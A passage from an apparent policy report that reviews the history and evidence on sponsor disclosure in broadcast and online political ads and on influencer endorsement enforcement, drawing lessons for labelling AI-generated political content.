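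A California referendum showed how little of this remained by 1980. Proposition 10 would have required separate smoking and non-smoking areas in most enclosed public places and workplaces. The advertisements against it ended by naming the committee that bought them, Californians Against Regulatory Excess. Richard Kalish, who was campaigning for the measure, wrote twice to every radio and television station in the state. He said that nearly all the committee's money came from the tobacco industry and asked them to say so on air.

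Of the 155 stations that had run the advertisements, 58 replied, and only 11 of those addressed who the sponsor was. Apparently none changed the announcement. Voters rejected the proposition, though nobody knows whether the line "Paid for by the Tobacco Industry" would have changed the result.

The committee later admitted that tobacco companies had supplied virtually all its funds. FCC staff decided that funding alone did not require stations to name the companies as sponsors. The test was whether the companies had editorial control over the advertisements, and the staff found no evidence that they did. They added that a station that named the tobacco industry would have been acting just as reasonably. In *Loveday v. Federal Communications Commission* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that a station faced with an undocumented accusation and an undocumented denial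 could take the sponsor's word. The court also had "grave doubts" that the FCC could have demanded more.

The editorial-control test makes it easy for sponsors to avoid being identified, since a donor that provides all the money for a committee opposing regulation of that donor rarely needs to approve the scripts.

FCC staff have occasionally looked further. In a dispute over advertisements about a cigarette tax, complainants showed that all but $20 of a committee's donations came from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association. The committee's only two members were registered lobbyists for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. One station replied that the Institute had no editorial control, but offered no evidence. The staff found a "very strong presumption" that the Institute was the true sponsor, according to *Cigarette tax ads must identify hidden sponsor, FCC says*, by the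 Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The ruling was advisory and depended on research by outsiders. If the complainants had only suspected the Institute's role, the stations could probably have relied on the California decision.

An AI label can be accurate but uninformative in the same way. "This video contains digitally enhanced elements" is true of both an advertisement with corrected colours and one with an invented confession. States can prevent this evasion by dictating the label's wording, as New York and Oregon do by requiring the word "manipulated". The FCC did the same in 1962, when it told stations exactly how to announce broadcasts by the Communist Party, including the phrase "a Communist organization".

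### Asking without checking

Around 2020, taking a sponsor's word became a security issue. A Chinese government body had used a subsidiary to lease almost all the airtime of a Washington-area station without disclosing the connection, and the FCC had information that Russia was paying middlemen to place its state media on American radio. In 2021 the FCC adopted a rule requiring stations that leased out airtime to tell the lessee about the disclosure requirement and ask whether it, or anyone it knew of further back in the production chain, was a foreign governmental entity. The station then had to search for the lessee in the Justice Department's register of foreign agents and the FCC's reports on foreign media outlets, and keep a record of these steps.

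Broadcasters successfully challenged an FCC requirement that they search two websites. Section 317 requires stations to seek information from employees and from people they deal with directly, and in *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not add the websites to that list. The court wrote that the statute created "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation". The search might have taken only a few minutes, but the ruling did not depend on its length.

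*NAB v. FCC*, a critique on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, argues that Congress may have meant those two sources as a minimum. It also points out that Congress wrote the diligence clause with bribed disc jockeys in mind, whereas a front for a foreign government has good reason to lie when a station asks. The second point is strong as policy but weaker as a reading of the statute, because the phrase "from its employees, and from other persons with whom it deals directly" is quite specific.

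Under the FCC's 2024 replacement, a station can either certify that it has made the inquiries and ask the lessee to certify its own status, or ask the lessee to look itself up in the two government sources and send a screenshot. The station has complied once it has asked, even if the lessee ignores the request or lies. The D.C. Circuit upheld this version, including against a free-speech challenge, in *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025).

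Asking still has some value, because a lessee that might have kept quiet must now lie in writing or refuse to answer, and either could help an investigator later. But what viewers are told still depends on the sponsor's honesty. The FCC's proposal on AI in political commercials also relied on asking the advertiser, so it would have worked best on campaigns with no reason to conceal their use of AI.

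Secret payment leaves no trace in a recording, but a file made with AI may carry a hidden mark, as the European and Chinese rules require. A station or platform could check for the mark instead of trusting the sponsor. The check would miss files whose mark had been removed, but it would catch sponsors who forgot to disclose AI use or hoped nobody would look. After the 2022 ruling, the FCC probably could not use section 317 to require such a check. Congress or a state could require one in a new law, within constitutional limits, because the court was interpreting the wording of one statute.

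### "I approve this message"

In 2002 Congress tried to use disclosure to change what campaigns said. The "stand by your ad" provision of the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act requires federal candidates to say in their own voices, in television and radio advertisements, that they approve the message. On television, candidates must either appear on screen or speak over a recognisable picture of themselves, and a written statement must then appear for at least four seconds. Supporters hoped that candidates would be embarrassed to attach their faces and voices to an attack.

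Attack advertisements made up a larger share of presidential advertising in 2012 than in 2000, before the provision took effect. This does not prove that the provision had no effect, because other changes may also have increased that share. The parties were moving further apart, and after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010 outside groups spent far more, much of it on attacks. Those groups have to name themselves and say that they are responsible for the content, but a candidate can benefit from their attacks without having to approve them on air. Campaigns might have been even more negative without the provision, but any restraint was too small to reverse the trend.

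The provision is one of the closest precedents for using an AI label as a deterrent, and conditions were favourable because the speaker could not easily disown the message, compliance was high and the statement was hard to miss. Embarrassment still did not outweigh what campaigns thought they gained from attacking. A campaign considering a deepfake faces a similar calculation, except that it may also be able to leave the label off. AI could be different if a label loses votes for the campaign that uses it, and only evidence about voters' reactions can settle whether it does.

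### Online, and out of Europe

For years, political advertisements on the internet largely avoided having to identify their sponsors. Facebook argued that its advertisements were too small to hold a sponsor notice, and in 2011 the Federal Election Commission could not agree on whether to exempt them. Under the commission's current rule, which took effect in March 2023, political advertisements placed for a fee on somebody else's website, app or platform must say who paid for them. If the full notice would take up more than a quarter of the advertisement, the sponsor can use a shorter one that names the payer and lets the viewer reach the rest in one step.

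This deals reasonably well with the excuse about size, but it does not cover a video that a campaign posts for free on its social media account, because the video is not an advertisement placed for a fee. Sinclair's segments and the National Association of Manufacturers' films escaped identification because they looked like news, and an online fake can escape it if nobody pays to distribute it. A law on AI labels can avoid this gap by basing the requirement on the content, whether or not anyone paid. Michigan's deepfake rule does this for part of the year, but its advertising rule does not.

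The European Union went much further in a regulation on political advertising that has applied since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must be labelled as political and show who sponsored it, which election or vote it concerns and whether the sponsor targeted it at particular groups. It must also direct readers to a fuller notice that includes the amounts paid, and online advertisements must go into a public European archive. Sponsors must declare that an advertisement is political, and publishers must make sure the information is complete. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. The definition of political advertising also covers messages meant to influence legislation, which makes it hard to apply automatically to millions of advertisements.

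Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU as the regulation took effect. Google blamed its broad definition of political advertising, and Meta blamed requirements it called unworkable. Both companies had an interest in making the regulation look bad, and leaving cost them little because political advertising is a small part of their income. Still, the largest online sellers of advertising in Europe now have no political advertisements to label or add to their European archives. Parties can still post videos to their followers without a sponsor line.

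An AI-labelling law could produce the same result if it made platforms liable for every unlabelled political advertisement. Platforms can check whether an advertiser declared using AI, but they cannot reliably detect undeclared use, so they might refuse all political advertisements to avoid the risk. A European party that posted a deepfake for free would still have to disclose it under the AI Act, but no advertising sales team would see the video before it was published.

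## Do "paid for by" lines change how voters judge an ad?

The ads by Californians Against Regulatory Excess named their sponsor, as the law required. In experiments, voters usually respond about the same way to an ad with a sponsor line like theirs as to an ad with no line.

Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, recruited 2,020 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website for small paid tasks. The participants read about an invented state senate race, rated both candidates on a five-point scale and then watched a professionally made ad accusing the incumbent, Mike Erickson, of voting twice to raise his own pay. Only the end of the ad differed between groups. One group got no sponsor line. Another got the standard federal wording for outside groups, which named an organisation called USA Forward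 as the payer and said no candidate had authorised the ad.

Erickson's rating fell by more than a point in every group. The standard line made no statistically significant difference to the size of the fall or to the share of participants who would vote for him. With about 290 people in each group, the experiment could probably have detected a large effect but might have missed a small one.

Lesenyie also found, in a policy brief on randomised experiments comparing disclosure rules, that in most cases an ad with the standard line worked no differently from one with no disclosure. This is partly because of the names sponsors choose. *Reading the Fine Print* points out that groups fighting ballot measures often pick names that suggest a grassroots movement, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes", and use them for a single campaign. Voters learn little from such a name beyond the position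 the ad has already taken.

### Why an unknown group makes a good attacker

The sponsor's identity does matter when it means something to the viewer. In *Attacks without Consequence?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments in which everyone watched the same negative ad and only the sponsor changed. Candidates did better when a party or an outside group attacked on their behalf, especially a group. According to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, participants thought least of the candidate when they believed the candidate had sponsored the ad, and most when they believed an outside group had.

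There are two plausible reasons why an attack ad might work better when a group sponsors it than when a candidate does. Voters tend to punish candidates for going negative, but they may not connect a group's attack with the candidate who benefits. They may also find the group more believable, since a candidate obviously wants to win. *Online political adverts* (Stafford, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier American experiment in which an unknown group persuaded people better than either a candidate or a well-known interest group. A well-known group has opponents who will discount whatever it pays for, whereas voters have no prior reason to dislike an unknown group such as USA Forward.

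In the Erickson experiment, the attack did the least damage when it ended with "Paid for and approved by James Cook for State Senate", which named Erickson's opponent as the sponsor. This was the only version that hurt Erickson significantly less than an ad with no sponsor line, and some participants seem to have held the attack against Cook.

The experiment is also fairly close to a test of the "I approve this message" rule, but federal law makes candidates speak the approval themselves, whereas Cook's line was in the third person. Because the experiment changed the sponsor and added the approval at the same time, it cannot separate the effect of approving an attack from the effect of paying for it. If voters do punish the candidate, the rule gives candidates a reason to leave attacks to outside groups.

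### What naming the donors adds

*Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, a 2013 experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky, varied how much people learned about the interests behind an unknown group's attack ad. They concluded that voters "may discount a group-sponsored ad" once they know more about its funding (quoted in Reuters, *A neat trick that makes political ads more effective*). Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013) presented the result as support for the DISCLOSE Act, a Democratic bill responding to the *Citizens United* ruling and the anonymous spending that followed.

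Reuters also describes a 2015 experiment by the Wesleyan Media Project, which found that ads from unknown groups worked better than candidates' own ads, but that disclosing donors made the two equally effective. Dowling and Wichowsky warned more cautiously in their 2015 article that disclosure "may not completely offset the group advantage". Some of that advantage could survive because learning that a group has rich backers should make it less believable, but would not make voters blame the candidate it helps.

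The 2016 experiment tested putting donor information in the ad itself. One version of the sponsor line listed USA Forward's biggest donors, including Ted Clayton ($3 million) and the MFG Corporation ($2.7 million). Another, based on an idea from Yale law professor Heather Gerken, stated that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors".

The ad hurt Erickson somewhat less when it listed the donors than when it had no line, but the difference was not significant. Participants who saw the donor list were significantly more likely to say they would vote for him than those who saw Gerken's line, but not significantly more likely than those who saw the standard line or no line. Dowling and colleagues conclude that listing top donors "may be an effective reform". That is a generous reading of their results, although the earlier experiments point the same way.

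The test may also have underestimated the effect of donor disclosure. Ted Clayton and the MFG Corporation are fictional, so participants could react only to the size of the sums. "Paid for by the Tobacco Industry", the line that Richard Kalish wanted broadcast in California, would have given voters a familiar name and an obvious motive. Rules that require an outside group to list its top three donors on the ad, as the Campaign Legal Center's *Stopping Secret Spending* recommends, should therefore have the most effect when voters recognise the donors, and very little when the top donor is another committee with a bland name.

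Gerken's line did not weaken the attack. This is slightly surprising, because the 2013 experiment had suggested that a group loses credibility when voters learn that it hides its donors. Dowling and colleagues think the wording, one clause in the middle of a legal notice, may have been too subtle for an average voter.

### Who looks, who remembers and who understands

Participants in these experiments watched a single ad with no feed around it. In *Invisible transparency*, Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements of 177 German students as they scrolled through a mock Facebook feed of six ordinary posts and one party ad, which carried one of three notices. Afterwards the students said how many posts had been sponsored, and the researchers counted "one" as correct.

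| Notice on the party's ad | Looked at the notice | Recalled one sponsored post |
|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" (Facebook's old notice) | 36% | 10% |
| "Sponsored – paid for by [party]" (Facebook's notice from 2019) | 41% | 18% |
| The same words in a blue frame around the ad | 43% | 49% |

Most students never looked at the notice, whichever version they were shown. On average they spent about 14 seconds on the ad and roughly half a second on the notice. The blue frame hardly changed how many looked but greatly increased how many remembered. Of the students shown the 2019 notice, 41% looked at it, and only 19% of those gave the right answer afterwards, so about 8% of the group both saw the notice and remembered an ad. For the framed notice the figure was about 31%.

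The groups were small. Judging by the percentages, 17 of 35 students remembered the framed notice, compared with 7 of 39 for the notice Facebook was using. The comparison with the old notice is less reliable because the students who saw it took part months before the others. Still, the gap between the framed and unframed versions is too wide to be explained by the small samples.

The setting also affects whether people remember a disclosure. Jost and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Kruikemeier and others on political ads, in which 68% of participants remembered a "sponsored" notice on a Facebook post. Those participants did not see the post among six other posts.

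People can look at a notice without taking in the name on it. In an American eye-tracking experiment with 120 participants, Binford, Wojdynski and colleagues found that people looked at Facebook's newer political notice, but its wording did not help them understand who had paid for the ad.

Larger and plainer notices can still go unnoticed. In *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels*, Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues (2021) tested 17 variants of a notice on a Dutch trade union's video about the minimum wage, with 2,424 participants. The text notices appeared in large white letters on a black background for ten seconds, but most of them went unnoticed by most people shown them, according to participants' own reports. The two exceptions among the text notices were modelled on a proposed EU law and an Irish bill, and each needed two screens.

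People who missed the notice judged the message and the advertiser, a union, much as the control group did. Those who noticed it understood the union's goals better. This is weaker evidence that the notice helped, because people were randomly assigned to receive a notice but not to notice it, and attentive viewers would probably have understood the union's goals better anyway.

*Shielding citizens?* (2024), a later article by four of the same researchers, avoids this problem by comparing everyone who received a notice with everyone who did not. It covers 1,331 people who watched the same union video, and it probably shares participants with the earlier report. Only 30% remembered a notice, and even that may be too high, because 34 people in the control group remembered one they had never received. That is about a quarter of the control group, based on the average of 133 people across the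 ten groups.

Two of the nine notices, modelled on the proposed EU law and on an American bill, the Honest Ads Act, increased persuasion knowledge, the awareness that somebody is trying to influence you and how. The increases were 0.33 and 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 SD. However, three of the seven questions in this measure asked about the union by name, for example whether it had paid for the video. The researchers had removed the union's name from the video, so anyone who read "paid for by" and the name in the notice could answer those questions. The notices clearly told some viewers who the sponsor was, but they may not have made them warier.

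None of the nine notices changed opinions on the minimum wage. The researchers also measured trust in the source, liking for the ad and intentions such as sharing it, which makes 36 comparisons in all. Two were significant, with one notice making viewers trust the source more and another making them like the ad less. If no notice had any effect, about two of the 36 tests would still be significant by chance.

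### A party logo and the small print

Stafford and colleagues tested how a notice identifying a political opponent affects trust in an ad. They took three real Facebook ads from Britain and changed the apparent sponsor to the Labour Party, the Conservative Party or a group with no obvious allegiance. The party's name appeared in three places, and its logo replaced the group's. Among 201 Labour and Conservative supporters, ads that appeared to come from their own party scored about one point higher for trust, on a seven-point scale, than the same ads from the opposing party. Ads from the neutral-sounding group scored in between. A second experiment with 404 people found the same pattern with smaller effects.

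One of the ads called for investment in shipbuilding, which participants thought sounded more like a Conservative message. It came from Keep Britain Afloat, a campaign connected to Labour through the trade union Unite. Conservative supporters trusted the ad more when it came from Keep Britain Afloat than when it came from Labour, and about as much as when it came from their own party.

British law now requires online political material to carry an imprint, a line giving the name and address of the promoter and of anyone the promoter acts for. In a further experiment with 1,108 people, Stafford and colleagues kept the neutral group's name and logo on the ads and changed only the imprint. Some imprints named a party, others named a group linked to one, and the rest named only the neutral group.

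An imprint from the participant's own party did not produce significantly more trust than one from the opposing party. The only reliable difference was that people found an ad more trustworthy and more interesting when the imprint named the neutral group than when it named the party they opposed. Some people evidently read the imprint and thought less of the ad when it named an opponent. But a campaign can avoid this effect, as the tobacco companies did in California, by naming a group instead, where the law allows it.

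### Through journalists and opponents

Even if hardly any voters read the line, disclosure could still influence an election, because journalists and rival campaigns search stations' political files and other records. This works only if the records contain the real source, somebody traces it before the vote, and voters hear about it and care.

Wood (2022, *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*) ran two survey experiments on American primary elections and found that voters preferred candidates who discouraged anonymous money. Voters also turned against candidates who broke campaign finance rules, even when they liked those candidates' policies. In the first experiment, 504 people chose between two candidates for a state senate. Some also saw grades from a group of transparency advocates, which gave one candidate an A for disclosing more than the law required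 and the other a C because of support from groups with anonymous donors.

Evidence from real elections is similar. Wood describes earlier research with Christian Grose on the Federal Election Commission's random audits, which found that incumbents lost support at the next election after an audit revealed violations. The commission chose campaigns at random, so it was not targeting politicians already in trouble, although campaigns that break the rules may be weaker in other ways. Few voters read audit reports, so journalists or opponents presumably passed on the findings. But the audits exposed violations, which are more newsworthy than the name of a lawful donor. Wood also acknowledges that party labels influence voters more than campaign finance does in general elections.

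Journalists and campaigners sometimes trace the money behind political ads. During the 2019 British general election, reporters linked apparently independent advertisers, including 3rd Party Limited and the Fair Tax Campaign, to political parties. The complainants in the cigarette-tax dispute traced a committee's money to the Tobacco Institute. The records can therefore be useful, but we cannot tell from these cases how often a misleading sponsor goes unexamined.

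Disclosure often doesn't reach the original source of the money. Wood's law article *Learning from Campaign Finance Information* gives the example of foreign money that reached a committee supporting Donald Trump through a limited liability company. The committee had to name the company, which did not have to name its own sources. Wood puts anonymous campaign spending since *Citizens United* at $1 billion or more, and considers that a large underestimate.

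Denes, Scanlon and Schulz (2022), in *Disclosure in Democracy*, found that groups tend to spend undisclosed money just before an election and often transfer it to other groups. If a reporter traces the payments only after the election, voters cannot use that information when they vote in it.

The experiments on donor disclosure skip these obstacles. Some gave participants a news report about a group's funding, which tests whether voters react once a journalist has written the story and they have read it. The audits are better evidence for the whole process, from the release of information to voters' reactions, because voters didn't receive the findings in a survey.

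### What a sponsor line cannot predict about an AI label

A sponsor line names someone with an interest in the result, and voters can use that interest to judge the message. If a tobacco company pays for an ad against smoking restrictions, its motive is a reason to doubt the argument. A "Made with AI" label doesn't reveal a motive, because a tobacco company and a cancer charity can use the same software. The experiments on named donors therefore provide no reason to expect that an AI label will weaken an argument. This fits the finding that a policy message was just as persuasive when people knew AI had written it.

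The weak effects of sponsor lines are a poor guide to how well AI labels would work on fabricated footage. If the attack on Erickson had included a synthetic clip of him boasting about his pay rise, an AI label could have corrected viewers' belief that he said it, which a sponsor line could not. The findings on attention should carry over better, since an AI label has to compete for the same few seconds of attention in the same feed.

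Dobber and colleagues also tested a notice closer to a harm label, a traffic light that showed whether a fact-check had found the ad true, false or unclear. Participants did notice the traffic lights, and they found the ad less credible when the light was red or orange. But such a label requires a fact-check, and a campaign can declare its use of AI without one.

A journalist can use a public list of donors to go directly to the people behind an ad. A public file of advertisers' declarations about AI, like the one the FCC proposed in 2024, would show which ads to examine, but the journalist would still have to find out what the candidate really said.

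## What did the enforcement of endorsement disclosure achieve?

In most places where researchers have counted, most paid posts still carry no adequate label, although regulators have worked on the problem since social media became an advertising business. The law on paid recommendations covers anyone who praises a product in return for money or gifts, from a film star to a student with a few thousand Instagram followers. These people, like Jonathan Lockwood with his AI videos, can post without a station's permission.

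### A connection the audience would not expect

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, treats a hidden payment for a recommendation as deception. Its Endorsement Guides tell endorsers to disclose a "material connection" to the seller "clearly and conspicuously". A connection is material if the audience would not expect it and knowing about it would change how they judged the recommendation. Examples include payment, free or discounted products, family ties, early access to a product and the chance of winning a prize, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *Federal Trade Commission Releases First Updates to Endorsement Guides in 14 Years* (2023).

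The FTC completed the first Guides in 1980, when most endorsements appeared in television commercials. A film star who praised a food in a commercial did not have to mention the fee, because viewers assumed there was one. Under the same test, a star has to disclose payment on Instagram, because a paid post can look just like the holiday photographs around it. In 2009 the FTC rewrote the Guides with blogs in mind. A student who reviewed a games console on a blog, for example, had to mention that the maker had supplied it free. The 2009 version also stated explicitly that endorsers themselves could be liable.

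The next full revision came in 2023, by which time at least 72% of American adults used social media, according to the law firm Katten's *Federal Trade Commission Updates Endorsement Guides*. It defined a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is "difficult to miss" and that ordinary consumers can easily understand. Online, the disclosure must also be "unavoidable". Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a disclosure fails if readers can see the recommendation straight away but must click "more" to see the disclosure. It must also be in the same language as the advertisement. If an advertisement targets older people, the agency considers whether they, including those with poor sight or hearing, would notice and understand the disclosure.

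Unlike the FTC's standard, Michigan's AI law fixes the size of the notice's letters. A fixed size is easier for a campaign to follow and for an official to check, but a notice can meet it and still go unseen, for instance if the letters are pale on a pale background. That notice would fail the FTC's standard, but the standard leaves endorsers less certain about what is enough.

Liability extends beyond the person who posts. The FTC expects advertisers to monitor their endorsers, and an advertiser can be liable for a deceptive endorsement even when the endorser is not. A company that reposts a stranger's praise also becomes responsible for it. Advertising agencies, public relations firms and review brokers can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that an endorsement they helped to create or spread was deceptive. One commenter on the draft called it unreasonable to hold advertisers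 liable for endorsers they had no contract with, but the FTC disagreed. This liability gives advertisers a reason to police the people they pay. A similar AI law could hold a campaign liable for an unlabelled fake made by its consultant.

The Guides are not binding rules, however. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the FTC issues them as "administrative interpretations". Ignoring them is not in itself an offence, so the FTC must still prove in each case that the endorsement was deceptive, which makes it harder to fine anyone.

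### Letters, settlements and the search for a penalty

The FTC turned its attention to social media in December 2015 with a policy statement and guidance for businesses. Warner Bros. and the department store Lord & Taylor later settled without paying a fine, according to *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025). Warner Bros. had paid popular YouTubers to promote a video game, and Lord & Taylor had paid fashion influencers (people who earn money by promoting things to their followers) to post photographs of themselves in the same dress.

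In April 2017 the FTC wrote to about 90 influencers and marketers to remind them of their duty to disclose, and in September it sent firmer warnings to 21 of the influencers. It also brought its first case against individual influencers. Trevor Martin and Thomas Cassell had posted videos of themselves winning on CSGO Lotto, a website where players gambled with virtual weapon designs from the game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. They did not reveal that they owned the website. The company had also paid other influencers between $2,500 and $55,000 to promote it, under contracts that forbade them to criticise it. The settlement required Martin and Cassell to disclose such connections in future but did not require them to pay anything.

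Teami, which sold diet teas through celebrities' Instagram posts, paid $1 million in a 2020 settlement with the FTC. Ershov and colleagues point out that celebrities can charge around $250,000 for a post, so the settlement cost about as much as four posts. They also found that the FTC had never fined an influencer. The agency learned of cases mainly from complaints and wrote only to the most famous people, so an influencer with 20,000 followers had little to fear.

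For decades the FTC had made companies repay their customers by using section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to ask a federal court for an injunction. This was its easiest way of recovering money until April 2021, when the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender, that section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. The FTC could still get an order stopping a company from paying for unlabelled praise. But to recover customers' money, it generally had to win an administrative case first and then go to court, or show that the company had broken a formal rule, and the Guides are not formal rules.

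That October the FTC tried an older power under the FTC Act, which allows civil penalties against a company that knowingly does something the FTC has already found deceptive in a contested case, even one against someone else. The FTC sent more than 700 companies a notice listing such practices, including failure to disclose an unexpected material connection. The notice did not accuse the recipients of anything, but they would find it hard to claim later that they did not know these practices were deceptive, and each violation could bring a penalty of up to $43,792.

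The FTC then proposed a formal rule, which Steptoe interprets in *FTC Unveils New Endorsement Guides and Proposed Rule on Consumer Reviews* as an attempt to get large civil penalties for fake reviews. The final rule, which took effect in October 2024, bans fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones, and some undisclosed reviews by company insiders. It does not cover everything in the Guides, so the FTC still mostly has to use the slower route against an ordinary influencer's unlabelled paid post. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it suspected of breaking the rule.

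### How many paid posts carry a label?

Estimates of compliance range from 4% to 57%, largely because researchers counted different things.

| What researchers counted | Period | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos with affiliate links | 2017 | 10% |
| Pinterest posts with affiliate links | 2017 | 7% |
| Twitter posts that software judged to be sponsored | 2014–21 | 4% |
| Advertisements by British influencers on Instagram | 2021 | 35% |
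| Advertisements by British influencers on Instagram and TikTok | 2024 | 57% |
| European influencers who systematically disclosed | 2024 | 20% |

Undisclosed advertisements are hard to count because they carry no label, but some payments leave a trace. An affiliate link, for example, is a web address containing a code that identifies whoever posted it, so that a shop such as Amazon can pay that person a commission on sales. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, searched about 516,000 YouTube videos and 2.1 million Pinterest posts for these codes. They found affiliate links in 3,472 videos and 18,237 Pinterest posts, then checked the English-language descriptions for disclosures.

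An affiliate link almost proves a financial interest, so few of the advertisements Mathur and colleagues found can have been false positives. Their method misses advertisements paid for with flat fees, free gifts or commissions tracked through discount codes. It would also miss a disclosure spoken in a video, although they found none when they checked 20 videos.

The 10% figure overstates compliance. Most of the disclosures were phrases such as "Affiliate links may be present", which the FTC considers insufficient because people may not know what an affiliate link is. Only 1.8% of the videos and 2.4% of the Pinterest posts explained that the creator earned a commission, so compliance with the FTC's standard was about 2%.

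Flat fees leave no trace in a post, so Ershov and colleagues looked for advertising language instead. They collected every Twitter post from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands. About 773,000 posts carried a label such as #ad, and nearly 101 million did not. Their method had four steps:

1. They used the labelled posts as examples of advertising. Typical phrases were "use code" and "limited edition".
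2. As examples of ordinary conversation, they took unlabelled posts that contained common everyday phrases, such as "last night", and none of the common advertising phrases.
3. They removed those phrases and trained software to tell the two groups apart by the remaining words.
4. They ran the software on the other 97 million unlabelled posts, and it flagged 24% of them as advertisements.

They then corrected for the software's mistakes. In tests it had caught 89.2% of advertisements but had also wrongly flagged 8.2% of ordinary posts. If *s* is the true share of advertisements among the unlabelled posts, the software should flag

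0.892*s* + 0.082(1 − *s*) = 0.24

which gives an *s* of about 0.195. After adding back the ordinary posts used for training, that makes about 19 million hidden advertisements against 773,000 labelled ones, so 96% carried no label.

The result depends heavily on the 8.2%, which came from posts chosen because they looked ordinary. If the software wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary posts in the full collection, *s* would fall to about 0.06 and the unlabelled share of advertisements to about 88%. Ershov and colleagues also ran a conservative version, training the software on a random mix of unlabelled posts as if all of them were ordinary, and still estimated that 82% of advertisements were unlabelled. The exact share is uncertain, but it looks very unlikely that most advertisements were labelled.

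Their data also show that the FTC's activity had little effect on labelling. The average brand left 98.4% of its sponsored posts unlabelled in 2014 and 94.4% in 2021. In late 2019 the FTC told influencers to put the disclosure at the beginning of a post, and only nine of the 268 brands clearly moved theirs. These nine, mostly older companies such as Best Buy and Disney, also began to label a much larger share of their posts. The data end in 2021, too early to show whether the October 2021 notices had any effect.

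Disclosure may not be much more common on Instagram. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) covers more than a million posts by 400 influencers in Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Ershov and colleagues cite a non-disclosure rate of 88% for the American influencers in that study.

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds, used software in 2024 to screen more than 50,000 pieces of content from 509 accounts, and its experts then reviewed a sample. The Media Leader quoted an industry representative who welcomed a rise of 22 percentage points in the disclosure rate since 2021. But the two surveys covered different sets of accounts. The earlier one looked only at Instagram, where 65% of advertisements on 122 accounts were not clearly disclosed, according to the ASA's *Influencer ad disclosure report*. For the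 accounts in both surveys, the rate rose from 35% to 49%, according to Lewis Silkin's *ASA publishes new report on influencer transparency* (2025).

A rise of 14 points in three years is still a real improvement, and far larger than the one on Twitter. The ASA partly credited its monitoring and enforcement. These influencers may be unusual, though, since the ASA had singled them out for attention. A fifth of the advertisements counted as undisclosed carried a label such as "gifted" or "pr trip", which the ASA considers inadequate. Travel and fashion were among the worst sectors, with over half of advertisements not properly disclosed. The ASA checked travel influencers again in November 2025 for its *Travel Influencer Disclosure Snapshot Report*.

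In early 2024 the European Commission and consumer authorities in 24 countries checked 576 influencers. They found that 97% posted commercial content and 20% systematically disclosed it, according to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*. The 20% is a share of influencers, and one who labelled nine advertisements out of ten could be grouped with one who labelled none, so the share of labelled posts was probably higher. Only 34% of profiles made the disclosure visible without an extra step such as clicking "read more", Lewis Silkin reports. The authorities planned to investigate more than 300 of the influencers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Influencers face probes after EU-wide sweep* (2024).

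### What German influencers did when fines began

In October 2016 Germany's state media authorities announced that the disclosure law for traditional media also applied to social media, and explained how to comply. Lawsuits followed in 2017, and a fitness YouTuber had to pay more than €10,000 for an unlabelled video. The law had not changed, but influencers now had good reason to fear its enforcement. Spain did nothing similar, so *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2021) uses Spanish influencers as a comparison group.

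Ershov and Mitchell matched about 600 German influencers with a similar number of Spanish ones who worked in the same fields and had similar numbers of posts, likes and comments in 2015. They subtracted the change in Spain from the change in Germany, a method called difference-in-differences. If labelling had risen by ten points in Germany and by one in Spain, the estimated effect of German enforcement would be nine points. This works only if the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and they found no sign that the countries were diverging before November 2016.

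The share of posts with labels rose by about 9 percentage points, from about 5%. But advertisements' share of all posts also rose, by 3 to 8 percentage points depending on the software used to spot them. Influencers did not post more often, so advertisements replaced ordinary posts. Ershov and Mitchell put the increase in sponsored content at 12% in their 2025 published version. The share of unlabelled posts that were hidden advertisements also rose, by roughly a tenth.

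Their explanation starts from followers' preference for ordinary posts over advertisements. Without labels, followers have to guess which posts are advertisements, and they are a little suspicious of anything that looks commercial. Labelling a post makes it less popular, which discourages advertising. It also makes unlabelled posts look more trustworthy, which benefits any advertisement that escapes a label.

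Disclosure rules can make advertising more attractive if they lead readers to trust unlabelled posts more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlabelled advertisement used to get 70% as many likes as an ordinary post. New rules then force labels on one advertisement in ten, and readers ignore those. Advertising becomes more attractive than before if the unlabelled advertisements now get more than 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 78%, as many likes as ordinary posts. The outcome depends on how many advertisements escape labelling and how much extra trust they gain. The same could happen with AI-made political videos if viewers came to trust the ones without labels.

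The German evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that advertising increased. Ershov and Mitchell estimated the change in the relative popularity of hidden advertisements in eight ways. All eight estimates showed an increase, but only one was significant at the 5% level. Another possibility, which Mitchell raises in Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*, is that advertisers have to buy more advertisements if each one gets less engagement.

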